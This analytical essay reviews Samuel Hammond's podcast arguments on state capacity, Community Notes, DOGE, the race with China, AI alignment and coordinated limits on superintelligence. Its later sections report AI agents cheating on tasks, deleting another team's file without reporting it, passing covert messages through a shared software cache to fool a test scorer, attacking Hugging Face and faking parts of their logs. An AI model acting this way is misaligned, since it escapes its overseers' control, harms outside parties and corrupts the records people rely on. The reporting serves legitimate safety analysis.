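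Besides more experiments, Hammond wants government to avoid adopting technology too early, because a big project can lock an agency into an inferior system for years. He says government has historically done best as a "fast follower" of companies, copying what works. But he also thinks the gap between government and private firms endangers the state, and a follower is always behind. His advice therefore depends on government following quickly, which it isn't doing if a purchase takes two years while companies change how they work every few months.

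Hammond also says that giving Food and Drug Administration staff an AI assistant isn't enough while the law still requires the same slow procedure. In the theses, he calls for "firmware-level" reforms, meaning changes to the civil service, purchasing, administrative procedure and the structure of agencies.

He also expects some agencies to become obsolete, and wonders whether anyone will need the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration once self-driving cars have ended traffic deaths. The Tesla recall suggests that a regulator will still be needed to make companies fix faults, because one design choice in driving software can put the same fault into tens of thousands of cars.

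### Community Notes as a model institution

Hammond's main example of a more scalable institution is Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) that lets users attach corrections to misleading posts. He describes it as a move from a trust and safety team, which he calls "the elect", to something bottom-up. The system didn't take over all of that team's work, since notes add context but aren't used to decide which posts break the rules. It began as a pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021, before Elon Musk bought the company.

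Contributors write notes and rate each other's notes as helpful or not. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful, which researchers call bridging. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, give the formula for predicting how user *u* will rate note *n*, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

*r̂* = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and *i*ᵤ is how lenient the user is. The algorithm learns the viewpoints of the user and the note, *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ, from past ratings, without data on anyone's politics. The predicted rating goes up if *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ have the same sign and down if they differ in sign. The term *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. The 2022 system showed a note if *i*ₙ was at least 0.40.

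The algorithm picks the values that best fit the ratings, with a penalty for large ones. The penalty on *i*ₙ is five times the penalty on *f*ₙ, so the algorithm attributes support to shared viewpoint whenever it can.

Suppose that *μ* is 0.2, all users are equally lenient (*i*ᵤ = 0), and one camp has a viewpoint of +1 and the other −1. Three made-up notes with 20 ratings each then get these scores:

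| Note | Helpful votes, camp +1 | Helpful votes, camp −1 | Total helpful | *f*ₙ | *i*ₙ | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 0 | 0.50 | Yes |
| B | 16 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.30 | No |
| C | 20 of 20 | No ratings | 100% | 0.67 | 0.13 | No |

Note A wins despite having the fewest helpful votes. Note C's votes are unanimous, but it does worst because only one camp has rated it. A campaign can't push a note through just by recruiting more people from its own side, and Hammond is right to admire this.

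Notes that X does show have an effect. In a survey experiment by Wojcik and colleagues, most of them Twitter employees, people who saw a note were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from 2023 and compared those that received notes with similar posts that didn't. Reposts fell by 46.1% after a note appeared, but by only 11.6% over a post's whole life, which implies that about three-quarters of the reposting happened before the note appeared. The median wait for a post's first helpful note is 15.3 hours, according to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025).

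*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025), whose data run to June 2026, found that about 10% of notes reach the public and that this share has broadly declined since May 2024. About 87% of notes stay at "needs more ratings". *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that 30.2% of the notes that appeared between late 2022 and mid-2024 later disappeared.

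The system is also short of raters. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the number of notes rose 1.59 times while ratings per note fell 35%, according to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), so total ratings grew by only about 3%. Hammond offers the system as a way to scale, but this shortage leaves it much like the overloaded court.

A more basic problem is that the formula allows for only one kind of disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second, largely separate division, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement along the second division, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may simply have been worse. But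 a government using this method would have to make a political decision about which divisions count.

Bridging could help agencies with public consultations. AI will make it easy to send thousands of comments for one side, but a bridging score could pick out proposals supported by people who usually disagree. Agencies could also publish their code and data, as X does, so that outsiders can recalculate the scores. They would have to check that commenters are real people, because in a simulation that Andreou and Sirivianos cite, small coordinated groups could manipulate which notes appeared.

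Bridging would be a poor way to decide individual cases. X can leave 87% of notes without a verdict, but a court has to rule even when nobody agrees. Courts also exist partly to protect people whom both camps dislike. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system across languages, warns that bridging may neglect contentious claims that can be verified as true or false. The 2022 version also threw out roughly half of all raters and ratings, largely because those people had too often disagreed with the provisional results, and a democracy can't exclude its citizens that way.

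### DOGE and the constitutional reboot

Hammond doubts that ordinary politics can produce reform on the scale he wants. Companies start up and fail all the time, he says, but there is only one federal government, so it has to renew itself from within. He thinks it has done so in "constitutional resets" under Abraham Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt, and partly in the Great Society programmes of the 1960s. He sees the Trump administration as attempting another reset, though he disagrees with some of its positions on trade and immigration.

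Hammond was very optimistic about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) when he last met Raskin. DOGE, led at first by Elon Musk, was the administration's 2025 effort to cut and modernise federal agencies. On the podcast, Hammond still thinks that staying in the corridor would take something like DOGE, free of the political constraints and interest groups that usually block reform, but he calls the results a "huge mixed bag".

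Hammond says DOGE went after the foreign aid agency USAID first because the president had ordered a pause on foreign aid. He says DOGE's task was to use information technology to restore the president's control over the bureaucracy. He thinks the press has missed a lot of useful work behind the scenes. A friend of his had become chief information officer at the Department of Health and Human Services, where staff couldn't share files because they used different file systems. Hammond wants to fix such problems before AI agents arrive that could replace hundreds of thousands of federal employees.

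Musk left DOGE at the end of May 2025, before the episode came out, and USAID closed as an independent agency on 1 July. In November Scott Kupor, the government's personnel chief, told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a centralised body, with eight months left in its mandate. The federal workforce shrank by more than 200,000 in 2025, but total federal spending rose, mostly because of interest on the debt and programmes such as Social Security and Medicare. DOGE had little power to cut any of these.

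Cutting a government's workforce doesn't necessarily make it more capable. The Internal Revenue Service lost about a quarter of its staff between January and May 2025, according to the Treasury's inspector general for tax. Acemoglu and Robinson use tax revenue to measure how capable a state is, and in his own timeline, Hammond treats a collapse in audits as a sign of decline. AI might eventually make up for the lost staff, but it hadn't done so when they left.

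The corridor theory also gives a reason to distrust a reformer who faces no political constraints, because those constraints help society check the state. Prussia became despotic after its ruler escaped them, and in Acemoglu and Robinson's model a despotic state ends up less capable.

Hammond could fairly reply that he only wants to get past the interest groups that protect outdated procedures, but a body that answers only to the president also avoids other constraints. The most useful work he describes needed the least freedom from politics, since a chief information officer can fix file sharing with ordinary authority. Changing how the country approves drugs, the hardest reform he describes, needs an act of Congress, which DOGE couldn't pass.

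His historical examples only weakly support his case here. Roosevelt built the New Deal largely through laws that Congress passed, and when he tried to add friendly justices to the Supreme Court in 1937, Congress refused. Hammond writes in his theses that Congress will need to be more productive than at any time since Roosevelt, which is a better lesson from the period. Mowshowitz doubts that Congress can do this and would settle for a few big laws that let the rest of government react.

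### The safeguards in the 2025 paper

Bullock and colleagues are more cautious than Hammond is on the podcast. They recommend strong technical safeguards, regulation that adapts as the technology changes, and "hybrid" institutions in which people keep meaningful oversight of AI. They also want new ways for citizens to take part in government and technologies that protect privacy.

Some of this matches what he tells Raskin and Barcay. His experiments and feedback loops are a form of adaptive regulation, and a version of Community Notes could give citizens a new way to take part. Human oversight is harder to reconcile with his other remedies. On the podcast he suggests courts will need some kind of AI judge to keep up. In the theses he warns that extra process and oversight for government AI, such as those in a Biden administration directive, raise the risk of "systemic government failure".

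The two positions could be compatible if people checked only the most important decisions. An AI could sort files without anyone's approval, for example, while a person signed off on every refusal of benefits. But the reviewer would need enough time to question the AI's decision. An official who has to approve 500 refusals in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each, which is too little for meaningful oversight.

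The paper's safeguard matters even more if a body like DOGE is in charge. Bullock and colleagues worry that AI agents would take away officials' ability to refuse orders or leak information, and Hammond says DOGE was meant to bring officials back under the president's control. If AI agents replaced hundreds of thousands of officials, Congress or the courts would need the power to inspect those agents and switch them off. Hammond doesn't propose this on the podcast, although it would do more than any new tool to keep the state within the corridor.

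## Where Hammond and the hosts differ on alignment, China and superintelligence

When Raskin asks how society can get onto the narrow path, Hammond starts with competition between countries. He says the United States and its allies should do "whatever it takes" to stay ahead in AI chips, models and energy, and then get the rest of the world to adopt their technology.

### The race with China

Hammond's reasons begin with the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began across the Middle East and North Africa in late 2010. He thinks weaker states fell because Facebook suddenly let people organise and expose corruption. China noticed and took control of its information networks, which he says leaves it well adapted to a world full of open-source AI. If one side reaches very powerful AI first, it might pull far ahead, as the US did of the Soviet Union, and sell weaker states the tools to watch their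 citizens. Hammond would rather those tools came from the West, with built-in protections for privacy and civil liberties.

Controlling the network may help China less with AI than it did with Facebook, because anyone who has already downloaded an open model can run it offline. A government that runs the software on its own computers might also be able to switch off the built-in protections, and one that dislikes them could buy from another supplier. An American company could prevent tampering by running the system remotely, but then a foreign police force would depend on that company.

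Barcay adds that democracies may have won the twentieth century partly because industrial technology suited them, and that AI may suit centralised states better. Hammond agrees this is possible. If so, democracies could lead in AI and still lose ground to autocracies that benefit more from it.

To keep the lead, Hammond wants faster permits for power and data centres, international standards, and controls on exports of the best Nvidia chips. He compares a trillion-yuan ($138 billion) Chinese state fund to Stargate, the $500 billion plan by OpenAI and its partners to build data centres. If he means the venture fund China announced in March 2025, the comparison is loose, because that fund was supposed to raise its money over 20 years and also invest in fields such as quantum technology and hydrogen. President Trump soon moved to loosen chip controls, saying in December 2025 that he would let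 Nvidia sell its H200, a chip one generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers if the US government got 25% of the proceeds.

Raskin thinks winning the AI race with China is no help if the winner can't control what it has built, and that the idea of beating China rests on the unstated assumption that it can. Engineers who want to build a taller skyscraper have to understand more about foundations, but AI developers can build a more powerful model without understanding how it works inside. He would rather race to strengthen society, and later proposes an "Apollo mission" to upgrade its defences, since investors probably won't pay for them until it is too late.

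This is a good objection to racing, but a weaker one to export controls, which slow China down without requiring anyone else to speed up. A country with a two-year lead, unlike one with a two-month lead, can also spend six months testing a dangerous model and still be ahead. Hammond could have used this argument, but he would have to say when the leader should slow down, and he doesn't on the podcast.

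### Have models become easier to align?

Hammond disputes Raskin's premise, saying that the most powerful models of 2025 were far better aligned and easier to control than those of two or three years earlier. But he expects new problems from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. Raskin replies that OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, deceives people more than earlier models did. Hammond thinks such problems are solvable, and that basic access controls, which limit what a system can reach, can make AI behave acceptably even if nobody fully understands its inner workings.

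Raskin's o3 example is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and o3 came out better aligned than Claude 4 Opus, according to ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests*. The older GPT-4o often raised more concerns than Anthropic's models. But a model can do well overall and still deceive people more than its predecessor, so Raskin could be right about that behaviour.

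By late 2026 the best models gave Hammond better evidence. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December, reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example, in which an agent supposed to free up storage deleted a large file another team was using and didn't report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in only 0.8% of runs. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. The margins of error are wide, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

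At the other end, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Both models are recent, so newer models don't automatically behave better. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found in July 2026 that every model it tested on hacking tasks sometimes tried to cheat. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives rates of 12.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. These are minimum estimates, because the institute's AI monitor may have missed some cheating. According to The Decoder, the institute thinks training methods strongly affect how much a model cheats. A more powerful model could therefore behave better or worse than an older one, depending on how its developer trained it.

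An average also leaves out how bad the worst failures are. Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the model's system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model), explains that a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions it misbehaves.

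Anthropic's later reports suggest the same. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still rated the alignment risk of its best general-access model "very low". By September, Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk to "low". Its new Claude Mythos 5.1 ignored explicit constraints less often than previous models, but Anthropic's monitoring had caught it working around safety measures in rare cases.

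Good test results may also mislead if models recognise the test. An AI judge found that awareness of being tested shaped a real choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic didn't estimate whether this awareness made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

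### What happened when the access controls failed

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an independent evaluator, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

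Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat. They could all install software from a shared store, and they worked out how to leave each other messages by creating folders in its cache. They used these messages to look for ways to fool the program that scored the test, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but joined anyway.

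This is bad for Hammond's claim about access controls, though it doesn't refute it. Nobody needed to understand the models' inner workings to block this route, and stricter isolation would have stopped it. But the people who designed the controls had to think of every route in advance, while thousands of agents were looking for one they had missed. Suppose that each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out, and that they search independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is

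1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The agents at OpenAI also shared what they found, so one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others. A low failure rate for each agent should therefore not reassure a company much if it runs thousands of them.

Logs are also a weaker safeguard than they seem. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had faked small parts, making it look as if they had run different commands. The investigators relied heavily on AI to read the very long transcripts, and they warn that it was often unreliable.

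The incident is weaker evidence about ordinary office work, because the agents were taking a hacking test and some ran on an unusually persistent internal model. Anthropic has also reported its models hacking real organisations during safety tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Hammond had told Raskin to expect some "rogue AIs", such as one that carries out a ransomware attack. He was right, but he overestimated how easily basic controls would contain them.

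### Obedient AI in human conflicts

Hammond's more original point is that solving alignment would leave most of the big problems unsolved, because misaligned humans could still use a perfectly aligned AI to do harm. He imagines a man who sends an AI bot to harass his ex-girlfriend. The bot copies itself and keeps terrorising her, as he asked.

A developer can train a model to refuse such a request, so it matters whose wishes the model follows. In Hammond's example, it follows the user's. A model can also do better on one of the two problems and worse on the other. Mythos 5.1, for example, respected explicit constraints better than previous models but cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5.

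Refusals also fail sometimes. In Gray Swan's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards failed in 1.4% of single attempts to get help with chemical weapons. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. A developer might notice and block that person, but it can't notice or block someone running an open model at home.

Barcay doubts that alignment will be as easy as Hammond thinks, but he agrees to set the question aside and talk about institutions. This is reasonable because the woman in the example needs police and courts that can act quickly whether or not anyone solves alignment. Hammond writes in his theses that superintelligence would be dangerous and destabilising even if alignment turned out to be easy, and Mowshowitz emphatically agrees.

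### The Manhattan Project for AI safety

Barcay says that Hammond has called for a Manhattan Project for AI. Hammond points out that his 2023 proposal was for a Manhattan Project for AI *safety*. He made the proposal in Politico and expanded on it in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023).

The project would bring together the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety rules. It would speed up the construction of secure, government-owned data centres with no connection to outside networks (an "air gap"). It would compel the companies to collaborate on safety research, and to train and test risky models in secure facilities. It would also give outside scientists access to large models to study how they work, and give the government a platform for training its own models, which would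 protect sensitive data and hedge against corporate power.

Hammond borrowed the three risk tiers from the way laboratories handle dangerous germs:

| Tier | Work it covers | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Using or extending existing large models | Companies carry on as before |
| Orange | Models slightly more powerful than GPT-4 | Companies disclose plans confidentially, accept tests and audits, and keep the model's weights private |
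| Red | The largest training runs and other high-risk research | Companies work under official oversight, with the largest runs only in secure government data centres |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Hammond wanted the government to pay for models far more powerful than companies could afford, even ones that might be dangerous, so that researchers could see years in advance what was coming. He accepted a risk of accidentally creating a superintelligence because he preferred to find out under controlled conditions.

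On the podcast, Hammond calls a secret federal site with a five-gigawatt data centre "very dangerous". He also thinks it would slow AI down, because companies move much faster than the Defense Department. This is partly compatible with the joint venture he wanted in 2023, which would have been under a civilian agency, with the companies' own researchers doing much of the work. The plan he rejects would have the government build AI by itself.

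But some of the 2023 data centres would have been top secret and housed the most powerful models in the country. Forcing the largest training runs into them would have slowed the companies down, which is now his complaint about a federal lab. He doesn't acknowledge a change of mind, though he had good reason for one. In 2023 he put the cost of training GPT-4 at up to $200 million, so a few billion dollars could have put the government years ahead, but that was no longer enough once companies were planning to spend hundreds of billions.

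The case for his air gap looks stronger after the ExploitGym incident. Agents without internet access couldn't have attacked Hugging Face, although they could still have used a shared software store to communicate with each other and interfere with the test.

### Is superintelligence a choice?

Barcay's favourite of Hammond's 95 theses is that a unified superintelligence is "an ideological goal, not a fait accompli". Hammond explains that people can use machine learning to forecast the weather or work out how proteins fold without building a single system that surpasses humans at everything. He sees a market for agents that do routine office work, but little demand for what he calls a "sky god". He thinks that if somebody builds one, it will be because of a few chief executives and an almost messianic culture in Silicon Valley. Barcay agrees, and cites the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's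 view that people should build AI as tools rather than creatures.

Cal Newport, another computer scientist, similarly argues that the labs could concentrate on useful products and follow ordinary safety rules, but that their ideological commitment to superintelligence seems to stop them.

Mowshowitz only partly disagrees with Hammond. He accepts that superintelligence isn't inevitable and that it can be an ideological goal, but he doesn't think it is primarily one. He expects it to be extremely hard to avoid entirely, though he thinks people have a lot of control over its form.

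Hammond's own 2023 essay supports Mowshowitz here. He wrote in it that AGI was coming "whether we like it or not", and that superintelligence would be the next milestone once AI could automate AI research. If companies want agents that do skilled work, they will also want agents that do AI research, so they could reach superintelligence through a series of profitable steps without anyone choosing it as a goal.

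This is also hard to fit with Hammond's belief in large historical forces. He tells Barcay that society has to accept some technologies and their consequences as a package deal, but says superintelligence depends on a handful of people and isn't "this big structural thing". Both could be true if cheap, capable AI is unavoidable but superintelligence is something people can still influence. Hammond would then need to explain at what point AI development stops being driven by profit and starts being driven by ideology. His proposed Manhattan Project makes this harder, because it would have funded the kind of models there was no market for.

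### What China wants

Hammond says China is "certainly" not racing to build a sky god, and cares more about automating factories. Official policy mostly supports him. The "AI Plus" plan that China's State Council published in August 2025 aims to spread AI through industry, science and public services, and its targets are for how widely people use it.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Hammond's "certainly" was therefore too strong, at least for Chinese companies.

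A November essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), warns about superintelligence. It says that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay suggests that Chinese officials might be willing to discuss limits, but it doesn't prove that China would hold back, since American labs issue similar warnings while building more powerful models.

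If Hammond is right about China, the case for an all-out race is weaker. The US might need to compete with China on chips and factories, but it wouldn't need to build a superintelligence just because China was about to.

### Agreeing on limits

Raskin says that avoiding superintelligence, or deploying it safely, requires escaping traps in which everyone keeps going for fear of losing to somebody else. He says the fear that everyone will lose has to become stronger than the fear that a rival will win. Hammond agrees "100%". He thinks so few companies and countries can build such systems in the near term that they should be able to coordinate, as governments have over nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

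Those precedents are mixed. The US and the Soviet Union failed to agree on international control of atomic energy in 1946, and the International Atomic Energy Agency wasn't founded until 1957. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. AI might be somewhat easier to monitor than biological weapons because the largest data centres are hard to hide, but outsiders can't easily detect improvements in training methods.

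Hammond also compares the labs' work to gain-of-function research, in which biologists deliberately make an organism more dangerous, for example more infectious, to study it. He had used the same comparison for his red tier. Barcay thinks such research is arrogant because it assumes people can control what they create. Hammond jokes that at least AI models don't get into your respiratory tract, and Barcay replies that they get into your economy and politics.

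In November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed the kind of coordination that Hammond and Raskin had in mind. Under the plan, which The Next Web describes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

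Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, and *N* is the number of words. (Real models use pieces of words.) A model that always gives the right word a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. At 50% the perplexity falls to 2. Lower is better, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity.

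Anthropic already supported a "coordinated, verifiable approach" to pacing AI development, as it wrote in an assessment of its models' cybersecurity incidents. On 4 December its co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. But he objected that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, that labs could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

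The last objection is especially serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a lab could stay within the limit while its agents kept improving. Hammond expected this kind of training to cause new problems, and Anthropic says that stopping models from cheating during it gets harder as they advance. A limit based only on perplexity could therefore encourage the training most likely to produce agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face.
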